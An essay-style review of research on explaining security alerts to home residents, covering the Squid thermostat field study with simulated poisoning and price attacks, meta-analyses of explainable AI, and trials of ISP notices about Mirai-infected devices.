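In another master's thesis, *A personalized approach for communicating found anomalies in Netflow data to end-users*, De Hoog at Delft University of Technology compared machine-learning models for a home network detector on recorded traffic and found that a random forest worked best. De Hoog then wrote warnings by hand instead of generating them from that model, with four versions for each of four kinds of attack, and interviewed 22 people about them, partly online.

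Each version added one element to a basic warning: the attacker's intentions, the consequences, a metaphor to make the attack easier to grasp, or technical steps to fix the problem. For each attack, 21 participants ranked the four versions from most to least worrying, which gave 84 rankings. The version with consequences was ranked most worrying 33 times, more than any other, and the version with steps was ranked least worrying 42 times. Several participants found the steps reassuring, even when they doubted that they could carry them out. De Hoog had expected the steps to unsettle people by making them doubt their own competence.

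A resident may feel calmer after reading a list of steps but be no closer to fixing the problem, so designers who rely on a questionnaire about reassurance would overrate the message.

De Hoog also asked participants, in an open question, what a warning should contain. Thirteen wanted a solution, 11 wanted to know the cause, and eight wanted a way to get outside help, such as a phone number. Eight asked for more technical detail, while six wanted as little as possible. Two of the eight who wanted more detail wanted it for whoever would help them, not for themselves. One participant suggested putting the detail behind a "more information" button, which would serve both groups.

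All 21 participants knew or could work out what the flow-record terms duration, size and number of packets meant. Seven knew what a port was and eight knew roughly, while 11 did not know what a protocol was. A list of SHAP scores with flow duration at the top would therefore at least use a term that people understand.

Eighteen of the 21 participants wanted to receive warnings, and 14 said they would act immediately. The most common objection was that a warning might itself be an attack, and one participant wanted no warnings at all for this reason. An explanation can't remove this doubt, because a scammer can write a convincing explanation too. Residents need a way to confirm the alert through a channel they already trust, such as an app they installed themselves.

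These are stated preferences from a Dutch sample too small to rank them reliably, and de Hoog could not sort people into groups that wanted the same warning. The preferences suggest features worth testing in a larger experiment: a solution in every message, the cause for those who want it, and an easy way to reach a person.

### No experiment with a neural detector in the home

No published experiment appears to have shown residents explanations of an actual neural intrusion detector and recorded what they did. In the studies above, Jüttner and colleagues used real detection rules without giving reasons, Martone and colleagues gave reasons but had no detector, and de Hoog built a detector but wrote the warnings by hand.

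The closest experiment is *ContextBuddy* (2025), which tested an AI assistant that helps people investigate a detector's alerts. Twelve of its 13 participants had never used an intrusion detection system, and six knew nothing about tools for analysing network traffic. After half an hour of training, they judged alerts with the help of feature plots and AI-generated explanations. Average trust ratings in the three conditions ranged from 4.94 to 5.23, a small difference compared with the variation between participants. The explanations seem to have described a model built from decision trees, not a neural network. Participants also did an analyst's job in a laboratory, with training that home users would not get. The study suggests that novices can work with such plots and explanations, but with only 13 participants it was unlikely to detect an effect on trust.

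*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) examined explanations in people's homes, but those explanations described a simple glass-box model that controlled the heating.

The missing experiment could be simple. Residents would receive alerts from a trained neural detector, some true and some false. One group would also receive faithful explanations, in terms they could check against their own home. The researchers would count how many true alerts each group acted on and how many false ones it dismissed. If people without explanations dismissed half of the false alerts, the experiment would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. That assumes each person judged one false alert, and fewer people would be needed if each judged several. At the £2.50 that Jüttner and colleagues paid, 340 participants would cost £850 before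 the website's fees. Giving people alerts about devices they know would be harder.

### Explanations outside security

Researchers have tested explanations far more often in other fields, such as lending and medicine, and the results there suggest that security is not unusual. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. They call this correlation moderate in the abstract and weak in the main text. "Weak" is more accurate, because the correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust. The studies were not limited to lay people, and Atf and Lewis did not examine reliance.

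If the correlation reflected a difference between people with and without explanations, it would correspond to about 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.3 points on Haesen's trust scale. Haesen found a difference of half a point in the opposite direction, which is out of line with the average. However, the correlation may overstate the effect of explanations, since people who like a system may rate everything about it highly.

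Explanations also do little to improve decisions. The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People given an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people given the advice alone. The comparison with advice alone, which covered 7,706 participants, is the relevant one for a home detector because the resident gets the alert either way. Studies with a higher risk of bias found larger gains, so the true gain may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference overall.

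Individual experiments have found differences between types of explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each. Explanations that listed the important features, as SHAP and LIME do, did not improve accuracy. Counterfactual (smallest-change) explanations did, and people relied on the AI more when it was right, but they found these explanations harder to understand. Ratings of understanding, one of the three measures in the notification study, can therefore be lower for the explanation that helps people decide.

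*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations that give a single value with ones that give a range of values. Only the range made people rely on the AI significantly more than a control group did, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the case. Residents normally lack this information too. An app might tell a resident that the doorbell would have looked normal with a connection of between one and three minutes, without showing the other measurements that shaped the alert.

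More reliance is an improvement only if people also notice the AI's mistakes, and fluent text may make that harder. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research finding that people given long written explanations tend to believe whatever sounds plausible without checking it closely. It proposes offering supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to correct under-reliance without encouraging over-reliance. This would be hard to do in a home app, which would have to estimate the resident's trust from a few reactions to rare alerts.

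Feedback may matter more than the form of the explanation. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments for synergy, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Explanations were associated with positive synergy in studies that told participants whether their decisions had been right, and with negative synergy in studies that did not. The studies may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers call for experiments that vary feedback directly. The likely reason for the pattern is that people need to find out when the AI is wrong before they can learn which of its explanations to doubt. Households with a detector usually don't get this feedback.

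## A seven-week field study in ten homes

In most of those experiments, people spent a few minutes reading about devices they did not own. In early 2023, researchers from four British universities instead put an AI device into ten homes in England for seven weeks. They gave the 18 adult participants explanations of how it worked, then attacked it six times in each home. Two papers describe the study. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* deals mainly with what participants made of the explanations, and *Doing cybersecurity at home* (Vasalou, Benton and colleagues, 2025) examines how participants noticed and handled the attacks.

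The device was a heating controller called Squid, not an intrusion detector, and it contained no neural network. It raised no alerts, so residents had to notice for themselves, with help from the explanations, that something was wrong.

### A heating system with its workings on display

Squid controlled one radiator through a motorised valve, and residents operated it with an app on a tablet. Every half hour it chose a target temperature from the current price of energy:

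target temperature = *b* + *s* × price

Here *b* is the temperature the household would want if energy were free, and *s*, normally negative, is how much the desired temperature changes for each extra penny per kilowatt-hour. Squid started with *b* = 22 °C and *s* = −0.245, so it aimed for about 19.5 °C at 10p and 14.5 °C at 30p. Whenever a resident chose a different temperature, the software adjusted both numbers to fit that choice better. Each household had five profiles (nights, mornings, weekdays, evenings and weekends), each with its own copy of the model.

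This is a glass-box model, and about as simple as a learning system can be. The app plotted the line that relates temperature to price, showed *s* on a gauge with a red zone at each end, and kept a text log of every change that the residents or the AI made. Another page had four interactive charts, two of which also showed how uncertain the model was. These displays used the model's own numbers, so there was little doubt that they were faithful to it, whereas the faithfulness of SHAP or LIME scores for a neural network can be doubtful.

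After a 30-minute lesson, nine households used Squid normally for three weeks and the tenth for two weeks. A second lesson covered attacks, with a live demonstration. The team also provided a helper tool, a separate web page that asked four or five questions about what Squid was displaying, indicated whether there was an attack, and played a one-minute video about the remedy. Four weeks of attacks followed.

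### Three attacks that lower the temperature

Every attack lowered Squid's target temperature. The team fed the model false training data in the two poisoning attacks, and falsified the price without tampering with the model in the price attack. Each household went through each attack twice.

| Attack | What the team did | On the screen | In the room | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible poisoning | Entered 40 false settings of 7.5 or 10 °C over 20 minutes | Log entries that nobody in the home had made, low targets, gauge in the red | Buzzing valve, and cold until the reset | Reset the profile |
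| Hidden poisoning | Entered the same settings over an hour and hid them from the log | Low targets, gauge in the red | Buzzing valve, and cold until the reset | Reset the profile |
| Price attack | Tripled the energy prices for five hours | High prices, low targets, gauge normal | Cold during the attack only | Switch to manual mode |

The published settings imply that, at the study's average price of 12.5p, the poisoning attack's 40 false entries would lower the starting model's target from 19 °C to about 9 °C. The price attack was subtler. It would make a real price of 10p appear as 30p and lower the target from 19.5 to 14.5 °C, but 30p was not in itself suspicious because the tariff Squid used normally went up to 35p.

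### What the households noticed

| Attack | Noticed | Type correctly identified with the helper tool |
|---|---|---|
| Visible poisoning | By every household | 90% |
| Hidden poisoning | In all but one instance | 45% |
| Price attack | By half the households, three of them both times | 10% |

These figures add up to 47 attacks noticed out of 60, though Vasalou and colleagues elsewhere count 48, and in one place they count four households rather than five for the price attack. Despite these discrepancies, it is clear that people noticed attacks that left several traces but were much worse at working out what kind of attack it was.

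The training probably contributed to this. The live demonstration used visible poisoning, and when several participants later hurried through the helper tool's questions, their wrong answers most often led to a diagnosis of poisoning. Nearly all participants watched the video only once and learned from it that the remedy was a reset. Some concluded that the tool always gave the same advice. In a third of the attacks, participants reset the profile before consulting the tool. A reset does nothing against false prices, but the price attack ended by itself within five hours, so the reset could easily have seemed to work.

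Half the households also reported one or two attacks that had not happened, making eight false reports in total. Some had heard the valve buzz because of a hardware fault, and others did not recognise the temperatures that the starting model chose. In every case, the helper tool led them to conclude correctly that there was no attack. This is the study's best evidence that guidance can help residents dismiss a false alarm.

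Of the 56 suspicions, 48 were correct, but that proportion depends on how often the team attacked. If a household had false suspicions at the same rate but only one real attack a year, about 1 suspicion in 11 would be correct. People who did not expect attacks would presumably have fewer false suspicions, but they would also miss more attacks.

### The log, the cold and the gauge

Participants relied most on the log. One of them, Isaad (the names are pseudonyms), looked for entries that he had not made. This worked for visible poisoning but could not reveal the other two attacks. The researchers count the log among Squid's explanation features, but Isaad's way of using it required no understanding of the model.

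Seven participants noticed that the room was cold. The buzzing valve was less useful, and in four households it gave no helpful information. Fifteen participants began by checking the app regularly, often daily, but five of them later stopped and reacted only to what they felt or heard. Debora said of the later attacks, "I forgot about it and realised the room was cold".

The gauge was the only display that made hidden poisoning immediately visible, but several people misread it. Barış thought the red zone on the left meant the home was cold, while Aris thought red meant "you are spending everything". Three participants also put the gauge in the red through normal heating, without any attack, and two of them still used it as their main way of spotting attacks. The right-hand red zone began where the model would choose less than 12.2 °C at a price of 35p. By calculation, the starting model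 would choose 13.4 °C at that price, so a few ordinary adjustments could push it into the red.

Participants made little use of the page with the four charts, which gave the most detailed explanations. At the end of the first three weeks, they ranked six parts of the app from most used (6) to least used (1), and this page averaged 1.46, the lowest score. Use of the log rose sharply once the attacks began, but use of the charts stayed low. Nobody noticed that two of the four charts were fuller versions of charts elsewhere in the app. Barış objected to "four graphs for a radiator", and Kevin did not want to know how the AI worked as long as he was comfortable.

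Lack of understanding was not the main obstacle. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* reports that no participant had a wrong idea of what the AI was learning, while several users of a similar earlier thermostat did. Most participants could also explain the line on the temperature chart, but they struggled with the shaded areas showing uncertainty, and there is no particular evidence that they understood how the model updated itself. The improvement over the earlier thermostat may be due to the lessons and videos as much as to the displays.

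### An attack that looked like normal behaviour

Three participants reported noticing the low temperatures caused by the price attack but deciding that nothing was wrong, because they thought the high price explained them. Maya reasoned that Squid must have lowered the target because energy was expensive: "I was thinking it's the logic of the AI, basically."

The two papers interpret this remark in opposite ways. One uses it to show how Maya's understanding of the model helped her detect a price attack. The other, by Vasalou and colleagues, uses it as an example of a participant explaining an attack away, which fits the words better.

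On another occasion, the same reasoning led Maya to conclude correctly that there was no attack. She was suspicious of a target of 15 °C, but the chart showed that the model would choose 15 °C at about 30p. If an attacker had tripled a real price of 10p to 30p, the chart would have looked the same. A faithful explanation could show her that the temperature followed from the price, but not whether the price was true. An explanation of a neural detector's score has the same limitation when an attacker has manipulated the traffic that the detector measures.

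Participants also lacked a sense of what was normal. The prices came from 2019 and were unrelated to their bills, so twelve participants ignored them and looked only at temperatures. The team tested whether the temperatures people chose depended on the price and found no statistically significant link for any user. The AI and its explanations therefore depended on prices that hardly mattered to the participants.

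Resets made it harder for people to recognise normal behaviour. The average household reset a single profile 0.7 times in the weeks without attacks and 6.1 times in the four weeks with them. Each reset erased what the model had learned, and eight households did not consistently retrain it. Ernesto gave up retraining because another attack would only force another reset. People were then left with the starting model and sometimes mistook its unfamiliar, colder settings for an attack.

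### Participants who expected attacks

Residents with a real device would do worse than these participants, who had seen an attack, knew more were coming and earned a £10 voucher for each one they diagnosed. The team also timed the attacks for when people said they were usually at home. The researchers recruited nine of the ten households through their own social and professional networks, and all but one of the participants had a degree. The team had hoped to recruit 20 households from social housing but could not.

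The researchers also used only attacks that a person could perceive, leaving out attacks on privacy because a non-expert would see no trace of them. Many attacks that an intrusion detector looks for also leave residents little or nothing to notice.

No household used Squid without explanations, so the study cannot establish how much the explanations helped. Some people would have noticed the cold anyway, and a plain list of temperature settings might have revealed visible poisoning. Ten households are also too few to estimate detection rates for the public. The interviews are still valuable because they show how an explanation fits, or fails to fit, around dinner, children's bedtimes and work.

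Neither paper measures trust in Squid, though some participants talked about it. Isaad thought that people decide whether to trust a system "very quickly, very early", and then stop thinking about the AI. Maya said she would have been more watchful, and slower to trust Squid, if it had controlled every radiator. If they are typical, first impressions and the stakes may influence trust more than any chart.

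### Would a neural detector be harder to explain?

The researchers argue that if lay users cannot understand a very simple glass-box model, they are unlikely to do much better with a more powerful black-box model, whichever post-hoc method explains it. This argument has considerable merit. Squid had one input and two numbers, its displays were faithful, and participants had an hour of lessons and several weeks of practice. A home detector may have 70 inputs, its explanations may not match its reasoning, and its vendor will not visit users' homes to teach them.

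But the study only partly supports the premise that the simple model was too hard. Participants understood most of the charts and mainly lacked a reason to open them. The argument is also about understanding a whole model, while a resident who gets an alert needs a reason for one event. "Your doorbell contacted a server it has never used before" may be easier to judge than a gauge of price sensitivity, even though the detector behind it is far more complicated. The argument is therefore a strong objection to expecting residents to learn how a neural detector works, but a weaker one to giving them a single reason they can check.

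The study suggests that a faithful explanation is not enough. Neural detectors that produce their own explanations would remove some doubts about faithfulness, but residents could still ignore the explanations, misread them or use them to dismiss an attack as harmless.

### How people respond to notices about real infections

Researchers have studied what happens after internet providers tell customers that a device in their home is infected. The notices in these studies concerned the malware Mirai, whose scans have a recognisable fingerprint, so almost all the notices were accurate.

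In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), a European provider randomly assigned infected customers to three groups. It quarantined the first group, blocking all but 41 websites and showing a web page that explained the infection. The second group got only an email, and the third got nothing for 14 days.

| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
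|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The email made no detectable difference. Many homes became clean without being notified, partly because Mirai normally disappears when a device is restarted. Most of these homes then stayed clean, which the researchers could not explain, because most of their laboratory devices caught Mirai again within an hour of restarting.

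Many people did not read the emails or did not believe them. Of 16 customers interviewed from the email group, eight remembered receiving the message and six remembered reading it. Some customers had suspected phishing. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) reports similar distrust of emails from a Japanese web service that scans home devices. Although users had requested the scan themselves, 8% of those surveyed complained that the emails seemed untrustworthy.

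Understanding the problem seems to have mattered less than acting on it. About a third of the quarantined customers told the provider that they ran antivirus software on a computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. They took longer to remove Mirai, but 90% were clean within two weeks, and many had also unplugged a device. The share of clean homes was 92% with plainer numbered steps and 88% with the provider's technical notice, a difference that could be due to chance. Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, surveyed 95 customers after a similar trial and found no sign that those who understood the notice better followed more of its steps.

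The notice in that trial recommended five steps: find the infected device, change its password, restart it, reset the router and change the router's password. Among notified customers, 92% took at least one step and 24% took all five. Taking all five raised the probability of a successful cleanup by 32%, but receiving the notice had a stronger effect than the number of steps taken.

Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *The Thing Doesn't Have a Name*, listened by phone while 17 customers attempted the same steps. The provider could not tell customers which device was infected, so they had to guess. Most worked by elimination, and eight suspected a device that had recently given them trouble. One customer asked what the problem was, since "I do not experience any issues, right?" Only four completed every step. Fourteen (82%) were clean afterwards, though three of those were reinfected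 within two weeks. In the earlier trial, 74% got rid of Mirai without a notice, so the slightly higher rate here is weak evidence that the steps worked.

The customers also wanted to know whether the virus had gone, but they couldn't tell from their devices. A repeat scan could have shown this, though most people did not ask for one. Sasaki and colleagues' service notified 171 users of malware, and 67 came back for another check. Of those 67, 59 had improved. The outcomes for the 104 who did not return are unknown.

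Quarantine works by making an invisible infection inconvenient. Nine of the 76 customers Çetin and colleagues interviewed were dissatisfied or angry, and the most vocal had lost income from small businesses they ran on a home connection. The provider could justify this disruption because its notices were nearly always correct. A neural detector with many false alarms would cause the same disruption in uninfected homes.

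Sasaki and colleagues' figures give some idea of how many homes that could be. Their service found malware for 171 of 114,747 users, or 0.15%. The true share may be different because the users chose to be scanned and the service detects only infections that are active and visible from outside. At a rate of 0.15%, a check that wrongly flagged 1% of clean homes would send almost seven false notices for every true one. Nearly all the notices in the provider studies were true, so those studies cannot show whether residents would tell true notices from false ones.

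The Japanese service found no problem for 99% of its users. Of those surveyed, 96% rated it positively, and the benefit they mentioned most often was reassurance. But the service cannot detect threats that are invisible from the internet, so some users may have been more reassured than a clean result justified.
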